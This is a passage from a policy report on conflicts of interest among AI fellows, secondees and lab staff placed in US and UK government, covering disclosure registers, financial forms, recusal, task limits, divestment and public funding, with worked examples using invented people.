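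No published study appears to have compared the decisions of AI fellows, secondees or former lab staff with those of similar colleagues who lack such ties. For congressional fellows, the offices they turned down may provide a fair comparison, since most Horizon fellows receive more than one offer. If the offices that got a fellow went on to sponsor more bills in line with the funder's views than the offices that were turned down, the difference would be hard to explain by existing interest in AI, because both groups had tried to hire one. With only a few dozen fellows in Congress, such a study could detect only a large effect. It would also need a list of the declined offers, which only Horizon, the fellows and the offices could supply.

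## What disclosure should contain and what it can achieve

Researchers could more easily study how placements affect policy if governments published who their placed staff are, who pays them and what they work on. Today, how much an outsider can find out about a placed staff member depends mostly on the route that person took into government.

| Person | What the public can find | What is missing |
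| --- | --- | --- |
| Congressional fellow | In the Senate, quarterly reports with the payer's name and the amount; in the House, only what the programme or office announces | The payer's own donors; the bills the fellow works on |
| IPA assignee | Nothing as a matter of routine, though a freedom of information request may produce the agreement | The home employer's donors, and often any sign that the assignee exists |
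| US Tech Force manager | The list of partner companies | The manager's name, home employer, projects, shares and recusals |
| Chair of AISI | Outside roles, relevant shareholdings, sales, recusals and dates | The value of the shares and who bought them |

Of the four cases, the record is fullest for Ian Hogarth, AISI's part-time chair, whose declaration the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published online. Tech Force managers have the closest company ties, but their record contains the least information.

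US agencies already collect much of the information about these managers that the public lacks. According to the Department of Commerce's *Human Resources (HR) Bulletin #274, FY26* (2026), partner companies' nominees for Tech Force apply through job notices that don't appear in public searches. The bulletin calls for a detailed analysis of their planned duties to rule out unmanageable conflicts of interest, and directs them to contact the department's ethics office before appointment. It also lists AI "governance frameworks" among possible work areas, so some recruits may help write rules for how the department uses AI. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump’s Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026) quotes OPM's director, Scott Kupor, as saying "we can deal with the ethics issues". Outsiders who don't know the managers' names or employers can't check whether agencies have dealt with them.

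The Senate's reports on fellows are also less useful than the rule behind them suggests. For *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) examined 442 reports that the Senate received between April 2016 and July 2018. About 14% did not name the source of the fellow's pay, and about 14% left out the amount. Many fellows had no paperwork at all. POGO compared the files with an AAAS alumni directory and found both required forms for only 30% of 230 Senate placements from 2008 to 2018. The figure was 50% for the 2017–18 class, so compliance was improving, but reading the reports still required visiting a Senate office in person.

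POGO also linked two fellows to a particular energy bill, which is rarely possible. The American Nuclear Society had paid one of them $60,000 in the year he worked on the bill, and the society had lobbied on nuclear legislation that became part of it. POGO found the payment in the Senate files, but it knew about the fellows' work on the bill only because Senator Lisa Murkowski had publicly thanked them both for it.

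### Public and confidential financial forms

Executive branch officials report their own finances on one of two forms, and only one of them is open to the public.

Senior officials file the public form, OGE Form 278e. Under eCFR's *§ 2634.202 Public filer defined*, these officials include anyone whose job ranks above GS-15, the top grade of the main federal pay scale, and anyone on another scale whose basic pay is at least 120% of the GS-15 minimum. Military officers file it if they are brigadier generals, the equivalent, or higher.

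Under the rule, as reproduced by FindLaw, more junior employees file the confidential form, OGE Form 450, if they exercise significant judgement, without close supervision, over contracts, grants, regulation or other decisions that directly affect an outside organisation's finances. A contracting officer who independently writes the requirements for a large computer purchase should file. A grant reviewer whose superiors check every recommendation normally does not have to, though an agency can require the form from anyone whose duties might create a conflict.

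Anyone can get a public form by applying in writing with their name, occupation and address, according to the eCFR. The agency must provide the form within 30 days and normally destroys it after six years. The confidential form is released only if a federal court orders it or the Privacy Act allows it. It also omits asset values and income amounts, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Confidential Financial Disclosure*. So an agency's ethics lawyer may have to ask whether an employee's shares are worth $5,000 or $5 million.

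OPM told the Office of Legal Counsel that Tech Force employees would be at GS-14, so most will file the confidential financial disclosure form or none. The technology executives in the Army Reserve are lieutenant colonels, two grades below the rank at which officers must file the public form.

Kupor is senior enough that his financial disclosure reports are public, so outside groups can check them for conflicts of interest. In June 2026 he reported selling shares in Robinhood, a financial technology company and Tech Force partner. In August, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington raised the matter with OPM's inspector general in *OPM IG Complaint re Scott Kupor financial conflict of interest* (2026). The complaint is only an allegation, and Kupor may have done nothing wrong. But if a Tech Force manager had owned the same shares, no watchdog could have learned of it from a public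 form.

The public form covers the official's own assets, sources of income and any agreement to return to an employer, but not the donors behind a nonprofit that pays the official. POGO (2023) also pointed out that annual reports omit the date of appointment, so a reader can't tell whether earlier reports are missing.

### The White House science office's staff list

OSTP (2023) listed the names and titles of more than 130 people who worked there on 2 October, about nine months after Senator Grassley asked who was paying some of its staff. Fifteen had "fellow" in their titles and seven were consultants.

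Some of the titles make it fairly clear who pays. Presidential Innovation Fellows and US Digital Corps Fellows belong to government programmes, and two Air Force fellows presumably drew Air Force salaries. Other titles leave it unclear. Two people were each a "STEM Next Fellow/Senior Policy Advisor", which suggests an outside nonprofit but doesn't show whether it paid their whole salary or where its money came from. Two "Legislative Liaison Fellows" had no programme listed. The consultants might have received a government fee, an outside salary or neither. Tom Kalil had been an unpaid OSTP consultant while still working for Schmidt Futures, and on a list like this he would have looked the same as a consultant on the public payroll.

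The others, more than 110 people, had ordinary titles, such as "Assistant Director" or "Policy Advisor". The list doesn't mark IPA assignees, so some of these people could have been assignees. It has no start dates either. An official like Marc Aidinoff, whose outside funding lasted six weeks before he became acting chief of staff, would appear only under that title.

So the list does not show who paid the people on it, and it could not have answered Grassley's question. Adding each person's home employer, payer and ultimate funder would have answered most of it.

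### A model register entry

A public register could list ten facts about each placement. The example below uses an invented fellow, Clara Winslow, who works for a senator. Victor Hale, an investor with a large stake in a frontier lab, endowed the Larkfield Foundation. Larkfield provides 60% of the income of a nonprofit called Civic Science Fellows, which pays Winslow's stipend.

| Field | If the entry names only the last payer | Full entry |
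| --- | --- | --- |
| Person | Clara Winslow | Clara Winslow |
| Host office | The senator's personal office | The senator's personal office |
| Subjects worked on | Blank | Licensing of frontier models; chip exports; the numbers of any bills |
| Paymaster | Civic Science Fellows | Civic Science Fellows |
| Ultimate funder | Blank | Victor Hale, through the Larkfield Foundation (60%); other donors (40%); Hale owns shares in a frontier lab |
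| Amount | $130,000 a year | $130,000 a year, of which about $78,000 traces to Hale |
| Right of return | Blank | None |
| Retained equity | Blank | Shares in a former employer, an AI start-up, worth $15,001 to $50,000 |
| Recusals | Blank | Anything specific to that start-up |
| Dates | 1 September 2026 to 31 August 2027 | 1 September 2026 to 31 August 2027 |

The middle column shows roughly what a complete and honest Senate report would contain. It is all true, but a reader would conclude that a science charity was paying for advice on AI licences and would not learn of Hale. Something similar happened with four fellows whom the Asian Pacific American Institute for Congressional Studies sent to Congress in 2017 and 2018. POGO found that their reports correctly named the institute but not the sponsors of its fellowship programme, which included Coca-Cola, Wells Fargo and the American Petroleum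 Institute.

A determined reporter could trace Winslow's stipend back to Larkfield through the foundation's tax filings. Those filings often come out after the fellowship has ended, and a donor-advised fund would hide the original donor, as it does for more than half of Horizon's recorded grants. A workable rule would require a programme to name every funder that provides more than 5% of its income, and to state what percentage comes from sources it cannot or will not name. The host office could then decide whether to accept a fellow if, say, 59% of their pay comes from unnamed sources.

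How much each of the ten fields matters depends on the route. For a Tech Force manager, the US government is both the paymaster and the ultimate funder, so the concerns are the right of return and the retained equity.

### Experiments on disclosing a conflict

Disclosure is a popular remedy partly because it forbids nothing. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest includes it. But some experiments have found that disclosure can make advice worse.

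In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), students estimated the value of the coins in several jars. They saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate answers. Other students, who could examine the jars closely, gave them advice. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. The rest had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the estimator guessed high. Only some of their estimators learned about this conflict.

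| Adviser's position | Average value the adviser suggested | Average estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No conflict | About $16 | About $14 |
| Conflict, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| Conflict, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $6 instead of $3. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, so estimates were slightly higher with disclosure than without it. According to Cain and colleagues, some advisers exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, and some felt morally free to exaggerate because they had given fair warning.

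Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found the effect again with house prices in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). They also found that people corrected for biased advice better when they could see unbiased advice beside it. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2020), Deck and Tracy used coin jars again but gave advisers reputations to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure could still make bias worse, and that it might be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

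Other results are more favourable to disclosure. In a variation on the original experiment, advisers could refuse the conflicted payment, and more of them did so when they had to disclose it. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that some experiments find that feedback, sanctions and social norms reduce the harm. They doubt that these results carry over to real life, because disclosure works best in laboratories where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain was defending his own earlier finding, but the point applies well to AI fellows. A fellow who sincerely believes in export controls isn't lying, and a senator who knows who funds the fellow will still struggle to decide how much to discount the advice.

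Disclosure from adviser to advisee looks worse in the experiments than a public register would look in government, because the settings differ. Unlike the advisers in the experiments, fellows don't earn more each time a senator follows their advice, so they have less reason to exaggerate. Senators can also ask a second adviser, which is close to the remedy in the 2011 study. Most importantly, only the students learned of the conflict in the experiments, whereas journalists, rival companies and inspectors general can all read a register. They can notice, as CREW did, that an interest and a duty overlap, and ask someone to investigate without having to work out how biased the advice is.

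A register could also change behaviour before anyone starts work. A lab might hesitate to lend a researcher to a testing institute if its competitors would see the entry, and a recruit might sell shares rather than list them. The experiment in which advisers could turn down a conflict of interest makes this plausible, though nobody seems to have tested the effect on government staff.

### Privacy, harassment and recruitment

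The two-form system already takes privacy into account by making powerful officials' finances public while letting junior staff report privately to their agencies. Making every fellow file the public form would expose the holdings of people with modest influence, along with those of their spouses and dependent children.

Political retaliation is a more serious risk. By September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism, and a searchable register of fellows and their funders would have made it easy to find people to dismiss. Collin Burns lost his post at CAISI within days, most likely because of his previous employer. His career was already public, and reporters have been naming Horizon fellows since 2023, but a register would make such people quicker to find and could expose junior staff to online abuse.

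Some good candidates might then stay away. The Office of Legal Counsel quotes President Kennedy's 1961 warning that ethics laws could create "wholly unnecessary obstacles" to recruiting qualified people. Kennedy was discussing conflict-of-interest laws in general, and there is no good estimate of how many people disclosure deters.

These drawbacks come mainly from publishing personal finances and junior employees' names. Naming the funder does the fellow very little harm, since programmes already advertise their stipends and often announce where their fellows work. Some donors would object, but a donor who pays for government staff has a weaker claim to privacy than a junior aide does. A sensible register would therefore name the payer and funder of every placement. It would list only shareholdings relevant to the person's work, in broad bands, and give job titles instead of names for the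 most junior staff, although people could still guess who they were in a small office.

### Proposals to require disclosure

American proposals have focused on the House, which has no equivalent of the Senate's reports. In *Congress* (2016), POGO and five other groups, including the National Taxpayers Union, asked the House to make fellows disclose the source and rate of their outside pay. Fellows did not have to disclose this pay, although the six groups noted that House staff already had to report trips paid for by outside organizations.

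Representative Virginia Foxx, a North Carolina Republican, proposed writing the Senate rule into law for both chambers, and the House agreed by voice vote, according to Bill Sponsor's *House Amendment 69 to House Bill 1* (2019). The bill containing her amendment never passed the Senate. That September, Foxx and Harley Rouda, a California Democrat, promoted a separate resolution, listed in ProPublica's *Statements about H.CON.RES.62*, to make supervisors report their staff's outside pay. It did not take effect either.

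These proposals had support from both parties, but they shared the Senate rule's main weakness: offices would have had to name only the organisation paying the fellow directly. POGO recognised this problem in its review of the Senate files and also called for online publication and better enforcement. POGO places its own fellows in Congress and publishes a report on each one's stipend, dates and supervising office, so a small nonprofit can evidently manage the paperwork.

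For federal agencies, GAO's request that OPM collect data on IPA details is still the most practical proposal, although OPM rejected it. More recent pressure for disclosure concerns people from industry. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the Defense Department about two schemes to bring business and finance specialists into its contracting and investment offices. One office planned to hire 40 people from investment banks and private-equity and private-credit firms, with salaries of up to $438,000. *Warren Slams Department of Defense for Turning Over Contracting Office* (2026), published by her office, quotes her complaint that there appeared to be "no transparency provisions to determine who is taking part".

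Officials on such salaries would probably have to file the public form, because their pay is far above the threshold. But members of the public have to request each official's form by name, so they need to know who the officials are. Publishing a list of recruits and their previous employers would cost almost nothing and make the existing forms much more useful.

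## Recusal, firewalls and other limits on placements

A public register can show that a government AI tester still has a job at a lab, but it does not deal with the conflict of interest. To do that, a government has to limit what people on placements can work on, what they can own, what information they can see, or what they can do afterwards, or else change who chooses and pays them. Most of these limits also reduce the expertise the government gains from the placements.

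### Recusal at the National Science Foundation

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) relies heavily on recusal for its rotators, the academics it borrows to help award grants. Rotators must stand aside from any proposal from their own university. This disrupts NSF's work little, because its expert panels evaluated 48,100 proposals in fiscal year 2014 (Lerner, 2015, *Opportunities to Strengthen Controls over Rotator Conflicts of Interest*), and a recused rotator still has plenty of others to judge.

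Lerner, then NSF's inspector general, described a case in which recusal failed. A rotator who arrived at NSF in March 2012 had often written letters supporting other researchers' proposals. The rotator knew she could not review proposals from her own university, but nobody gave her a written rule about proposals from elsewhere that included a letter from her university. NSF's conflicts official asked her for a list of those proposals and said he never received it. She and her supervisor agreed to pass such proposals to colleagues, but she later reviewed several anyway. The rotator recommended funding one that contained her own letter and came from two researchers she had recently worked with.

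She was also more than ten months late with her financial disclosure form, which was blank when she first submitted it. She explained that she had been clearing a backlog in a troubled programme and had put off everything that was not crucial. That is believable, and an engineer at a busy AI testing institute could just as easily do the same.

When NSF's ethics official asked for an independent check of the grants, a manager put the rotator's supervisor, who had openly defended her, in charge of it. Before the reviewer had reported, the supervisor told management that the reviewer had found no bias. The reviewer saw little justification for the award and was "worried about positive bias". The supervisor lied to investigators about this and retired after NSF proposed to dismiss him.

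Lerner warned that this case involved one rotator in one division. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *NSF Controls to Mitigate IPA Conflicts of Interest* (2017), a later audit of the whole agency, found no fraud or illegal acts, and nearly all rotators had filed their 2016 disclosures on time. But recusal still depended on rotators' honesty, because NSF's software warned them when they opened a file in which they had a conflict but let them click past the warning. The auditors asked three rotators to try this. All three were visibly uncomfortable but got in, and one, who ran a division, could read the confidential reviews of her own proposal.

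NSF refused to build a technical block, saying the risk was very low and the software would cost more than it was worth. The auditors replied that NSF could at least stop assigning people to files where they had a conflict, which needed no new software. An AI institute has a stronger case for a technical block, because a lab could gain a lot from one look at a rival's unreleased model.

### An engineer on loan from one of five labs

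Recusal rules out much more of a borrowed employee's work when there are only a few companies to test. Suppose an institute tests models from five labs and borrows an engineer, Priya Nolan, from Lab A for a year of 220 working days. It plans for her to spend 30 days on each lab's model, 50 days building the tests used on all five models, and 20 days training colleagues and maintaining the institute's tools.

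The last column of the table covers a fellow in the same job who is paid by a foundation, owns no shares and has never worked for an AI lab.

| Recusal rule | Days of planned work left for Nolan | Days left for the fellow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 220 | 220 |
| Lab A's model only | 190 | 220 |
| Rivals' models as well | 70 | 220 |
| Shared tests as well | 20 | 220 |

The narrowest rule leaves Nolan four of the five labs and 86% of her time. But if she finds a serious danger in Lab B's model and Lab B delays its release, Lab A may win some of Lab B's customers. The second rule recuses her from all five models and leaves just under a third of her planned work.

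Shared tests, which every lab has to take, are harder still because Nolan knows what Lab A's model does badly and could leave those tasks out. She might do this without meaning to, by choosing the kinds of task that Lab A taught her to think important. Removing her from the shared tests would leave her with 20 days of work, or 9% of the job.

The law doesn't settle which rule is right. If Nolan worked for a US agency, section 208 would treat Lab A's finances as her own, though federal ethics regulations count only "direct and predictable" effects on those finances. A test that decides whether Lab A or Lab B gets a government contract would clearly have such an effect, but a routine test of Lab B's model might not, because nobody can say in advance who would gain from the result.

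Officials often recuse themselves only from matters that directly involve a particular company. openDemocracy reported that a British energy official had agreed to stand aside from any conversations involving the oil company BP. That would stop him from negotiating with BP, but a decision on gas prices or drilling could affect the company without anyone mentioning it.

The institute could recover some of Nolan's time by having her write a large pool of test tasks, from which permanent staff would secretly choose which to use. She could still leave out a whole type of task, so someone else would have to look for gaps. Hiding the name of the lab that made each model would probably help less, since an engineer may well recognise her own company's model from its answers.

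She could also spend much more time on work that even the strictest rule allows, such as teaching permanent staff how labs train models, repairing the testing software, or repeating old tests on models that nobody sells any more. Teaching may be the most valuable, because the institute keeps the knowledge after she leaves. But if this is all she can safely do, the institute could borrow her for two months instead of a year, or ask a retired engineer to do the work.

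### Limits on tasks

An agency can also define a job so that the conflict rarely comes up. OPM took a similar approach in July 2022, when its guidance barred people on IPA assignments from formally supervising federal staff.

OPM told NSF in September 2024 that rotators could not hold supervisory posts, but NSF did not comply. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of NSF's Use of Non-Federal Employees in Supervisory Positions* (2025) found rotators in 27 of these posts that October. They supervised 197 people directly and another 827 further down the chain, together about half the agency's workforce. Over the three months after OPM's instruction, NSF advertised two more supervisory jobs that were open to rotators.

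NSF moved rotators out of its senior executive posts in 2025. The agency told staff in a memo (NSF, 2025) that rotators would take new executive positions in which they would "retain program responsibility and authority" without supervising anyone. This satisfies OPM, which was concerned with the management of federal staff. It does little about conflicts of interest, because a rotator with authority over a research programme can still influence which projects get funded. Limiting job titles or line management may leave the same people making the important decisions.

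#### Energy company staff in the British energy department

The Department of Energy and Climate Change (DECC), which ran British energy policy until 2016, relied on contracts to limit what its secondees could do. A spokesperson told Utility Week that the contracts ensured no secondee was "placed in a position where there could be a conflict of interest".

That was hard to reconcile with one of the department's most important secondments. According to BusinessGreen's *Gas industry employee seconded to draft UK's energy policy*, DECC's head of capacity market design came from ESB, an Irish energy company that owned three gas-fired power stations. The capacity market was a scheme to pay power stations and other suppliers to be available when electricity is short. Standing aside from matters specific to ESB would have achieved little, because the market's rules affected every gas-fired power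 station. An AI company's employee working on a shared AI test would raise the same problem.

DECC also lacked the records to check its own limits. In reply to a freedom of information request, DECC (2013) listed 66 outside secondees since 2010. Thirteen had had the chance to give "limited input" into policy, including two from Shell and one each from ESB and Centrica, the owner of British Gas. The department said that none had drafted legislation, but its central records did not show which laws any of them had worked on. It also declined to find out which secondees had roles at the trade body Energy UK, because it estimated that asking every team would take more than three and a half working days. Two years later, DECC (2015) still held no central record of secondees' job titles, duties or supervisors. By then a secondee from InterGen, another owner of gas-fired power stations, was working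 in the directorate responsible for security of electricity supply.

A task limit needs a written list of what the person may and may not do, and someone outside the team to check it. Both take few resources. The bigger drawback is that the best-qualified person may not be able to do the job the department wanted them for.

### Selling shares and staying away from the home employer

Divestment removes the gain from a rising share price, as it did for AISI's chair. It can be expensive for the official, who gives up future gains and may owe tax. Divestment would not restore any of Nolan's lost days, because Lab A would still employ her. She also could not sell shares that had yet to vest.

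Banning Nolan from returning to her home employer would remove her hope of promotion there, but a secondment is meant to end with the person going back. Under a ban, she would be an ordinary government recruit who has to find a new job afterwards. She would also still be free to join Labs B to E, and might favour them too, since the patent examiners who favoured their future employers also favoured nearby firms that might have hired them. A government could ban her from all five labs for a year, but it would have to pay her for that year or accept that few engineers would apply.

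American rules usually restrict former staff's contact with the government rather than where they can work. A former NSF rotator can return to a university and lead an NSF-funded project immediately, but a substitute negotiator must handle dealings with NSF about the project for one year. The 2017 audit lists two further limits. Former staff may not represent anyone before federal officials for two years on specific matters that were under their responsibility in their last year at the agency, and they are permanently barred from doing so on matters they worked on personally.

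These rules stop people from lobbying their old colleagues, without making recruitment much harder. They don't stop a former tester from returning to the lab and explaining how the tests work. The rules also need enforcement. The auditors looked at 11 grants to rotators who had recently left and found two with no substitute negotiator. They also found that NSF had awarded one rotator $783,506 on the day the assignment ended, for a proposal submitted while the rotator still worked at NSF.

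### Rishi Sunak's job at Anthropic

Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister until July 2024, launched the institute that became AISI. In 2025 he asked the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which at the time vetted former ministers' jobs, about becoming a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic. He said he would give the pay to a charity he had set up with his wife.

ACOBA's advice letter, *Business Appointment Application* (2025), found no sign that the job was a reward. Sunak had met Anthropic's chief executive at a group discussion but never alone, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about the company. ACOBA was more concerned about his knowledge and contacts, and it let him take the job on five conditions.

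| Condition | When it ended | What it left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do not use or disclose privileged information from office | No end date | Outsiders cannot tell what informs private advice |
| Do not lobby the British government for Anthropic or use contacts to help it | July 2026 | Colleagues at Anthropic could still lobby |
| Do not advise on bids or contracts with the British government | July 2026 | Advice on business with other governments |
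| Advise only on strategy, economics and geopolitics that do not conflict with his time in office | July 2026 | "Strategy" covers a great deal |
| Do not initiate contact with the government for Anthropic | July 2026 | Officials could contact him, though he said he would have no contact with them |

The two years ran from the day Sunak left office, 14 months before the letter, so four of the five conditions had only about ten months left. ACOBA reasoned that information goes out of date, especially after a change of government. That is sensible for a former prime minister, but a single time limit would suit an AI tester less well. A tester's knowledge of an unreleased model may be worthless to a rival six months later, while the secret questions in a test stay valuable for as long as the institute uses them. The ban on using those questions should therefore last until the institute retires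 them.

Anthropic also promised in writing to keep Sunak's role separate from its lobbying and to have other senior staff deal with the government. A testing institute could ask the same of a secondee's home employer. Lab A could agree not to question Nolan about her government work and, for a year, to keep her off its preparations for the institute's tests. The institute would struggle to detect a breach, but managers at Lab A would know they were breaking a signed agreement.

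Britain has been slow to enforce such conditions. Civil Service World's *Acoba abolished as McFadden sets out plans for Ethics and Integrity Commission* noted that critics had long called ACOBA "toothless". The government closed ACOBA on 13 October 2025, a few weeks after the Sunak letter. *ACOBA’s closure* (2025) says that former ministers now apply to the independent adviser on ministerial standards, and former officials to the Civil Service Commission. Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office “should explore sanctions” for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the new Ethics and Integrity Commission was still urging the government to "explore sanctions" for people who break the rules.

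Safeguards are harder to defend when someone holds a government role and a company job at the same time. In September 2026 Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, joined Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. Stan's *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (2026) reports that the safeguards lasted five days before he resigned from ARIA, and members of parliament asked how the arrangement had been approved. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (2026) argued that British start-ups would have to compete with someone who was supposed to champion them. A secondee from a lab also serves two organisations at once, though usually in a much less prominent job.

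### A fellow with no shares

The foundation-funded fellow in the example keeps all 220 days under every recusal rule, because the fellow has no financial interest that would require recusal. The fellow also has no shares to sell and no company to be banned from returning to. But if the foundation believes that AI systems escaping human control is the greatest danger, and the fellow agrees, the fellow could spend the year building tests for that danger while the institute neglects fraud. A rule against working on anything the funder cares about would prevent this, but it would also remove nearly all of the fellow's job.

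The remedy therefore has to change how the fellow gets the job and the money. The host office could advertise the post openly and choose the fellow itself, without a programme picking the candidates first. This would stop a foundation's friends from deciding who is in the pool. But an office that needs a fellow because nobody there understands AI would struggle to judge applicants' technical skill, and it may simply choose people who share its own views. A selection panel that included outside specialists with different views about AI risk would help with both problems, though it would take longer.

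Pooling several donors' money helps only if no donor can steer it. Schmidt Futures' money did not meet that condition in at least one White House appointment, when officials matched the donor to a particular recruit. Blind funding goes further by hiding from donors which fellow they pay for, and from fellows whose money they receive. This seems to conflict with a public register, which fellows can also read, but the programme could publish each donor's name and share of the pool without linking any donor to a particular fellow.

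Even with a blind pool, donors can choose the subject, as they do with AAAS's AI fellows, and can withdraw their money if they dislike what the fellows do as a group. They could give up both powers by committing several years of funding in advance and letting host offices decide which subjects need people. Some would probably refuse, and a programme might learn something useful about its donors by asking.

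### Replacing private money with public money

Paying fellows with public money would remove the funder's influence over them altogether. The amounts are small by government standards. Replacing Horizon's recorded grants from 2022 to 2024 would have cost about $10 million a year.

Public fellowships already exist, with mixed results. The US Digital Corps, whose fellows the government hires and then lends to agencies, had 70 people in its 2024 class. The Presidential Management Fellows programme chose 825 finalists that year. In the decade before the government ended that programme in 2025, an average of about half its finalists never got a federal job, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Agencies had to pay an $8,000 fee on top of salary for each finalist they hired, and often took so long to hire that finalists went elsewhere. The institute wants Congress to give agencies dedicated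 money for US Tech Force recruits, and wants the White House to let those recruits move into permanent jobs without competing again, measures that would also suit AI fellows.

Higher pay, such as AISI's technical allowance, would help agencies recruit people directly, though AISI still pays far less than the labs. Government could instead reimburse a secondee's employer in full, but this is expensive. Rotators made up about 12% of NSF's workforce and 17% of its staff costs, according to a GAO summary published by EPTA, a network of parliamentary technology offices. On average, each rotator therefore cost roughly one and a half times as much as other staff. Reimbursing Anthropic for one employee at its average cost would use about an eighth of CAISI's annual budget.

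Reimbursement also leaves the secondee with a job to return to and can look like a subsidy. In 2012, DECC was reimbursing the salaries of 14 of its 23 secondees, while home organisations paid the other nine (DECC, 2012). *Government defends use of staff from energy giants* (Manning, 2012) quotes critics of both arrangements. Joss Garman of Greenpeace doubted that companies were lending staff "out of charity", while Caroline Lucas, a Green MP, found it "outrageous" that taxpayers were paying for people from fossil fuel companies.

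Congress used to get technical advice from its own Office of Technology Assessment, which studied subjects from acid rain to lie detectors until Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House, closed it in 1995. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) argues for rebuilding it. Max Moran writes for the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence on government, but the case for a new office doesn't depend on distrust of companies. A permanent office could serve both parties and, unlike most fellowships, keep specialists for decades.

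A revived Office of Technology Assessment would not fully replace fellows. A senator with two hours to respond to an amendment needs someone on hand and can't wait a year for a study. GAO also has a technology assessment team, so Congress would have to decide what a second office would add. A public office also depends on politicians who may dislike its findings, as the original office's closure in 1995 shows.

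### Would strict limits help lobbyists?

Defenders of placements reply that an office without a borrowed expert will ask a lobbyist instead. Moran reports that six of the largest technology companies together employ roughly 350 lobbyists, or one for every 1.5 members of Congress. In Britain, Transparency International UK found in *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) that AI-related lobbying of ministers in London and Edinburgh had grown eleven-fold in three years.

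The British capacity market supports part of this reply. Lockwood, Mitchell and Hoggett (2020), in *Incumbent lobbying as a barrier to forward-looking regulation*, used interviews and consultation documents to study why its rules came to favour power stations over demand-side response, in which customers are paid to use less electricity when supplies are short. New gas-fired power stations could get contracts of up to 15 years, while demand-side firms could get only one-year contracts. Large generators' repeated warnings of shortages had made officials hurry. The generators also held seven of the 13 seats on the energy department's expert group, and demand-side firms held one. After lobbying over Christmas 2013, the department dropped a way of charging for the scheme that would have rewarded customers for cutting their use at peak times.

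Lockwood and colleagues explain all of this without relying on secondees. Removing ESB's employee from the department would have left the expert group and the lobbying in place, and officials would have had one fewer person who understood the market. They propose an independent public body that has its own experts, holds open meetings and can demand data from companies.

But the same case undermines the idea that borrowed experts replace lobbyists. ESB had a seat on the expert group while its employee was on secondment to the department. Three of the other six generators on the group had also lent the department staff since 2010. The companies had both secondees and seats on the group, so the secondees did not free officials from depending on the industry.

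The objection that limits on placements can cost an office its expert is more convincing when a fellow's funder sells nothing to the government, because that fellow can check what a company's lobbyist says. If an office gives up such a fellow before it has the money to hire its own specialist, companies will probably be able to persuade it more easily. The objection doesn't apply to blocking access to a rival's files, writing down a secondee's duties or keeping test questions secret, since none of these would require an office to give up its expert.
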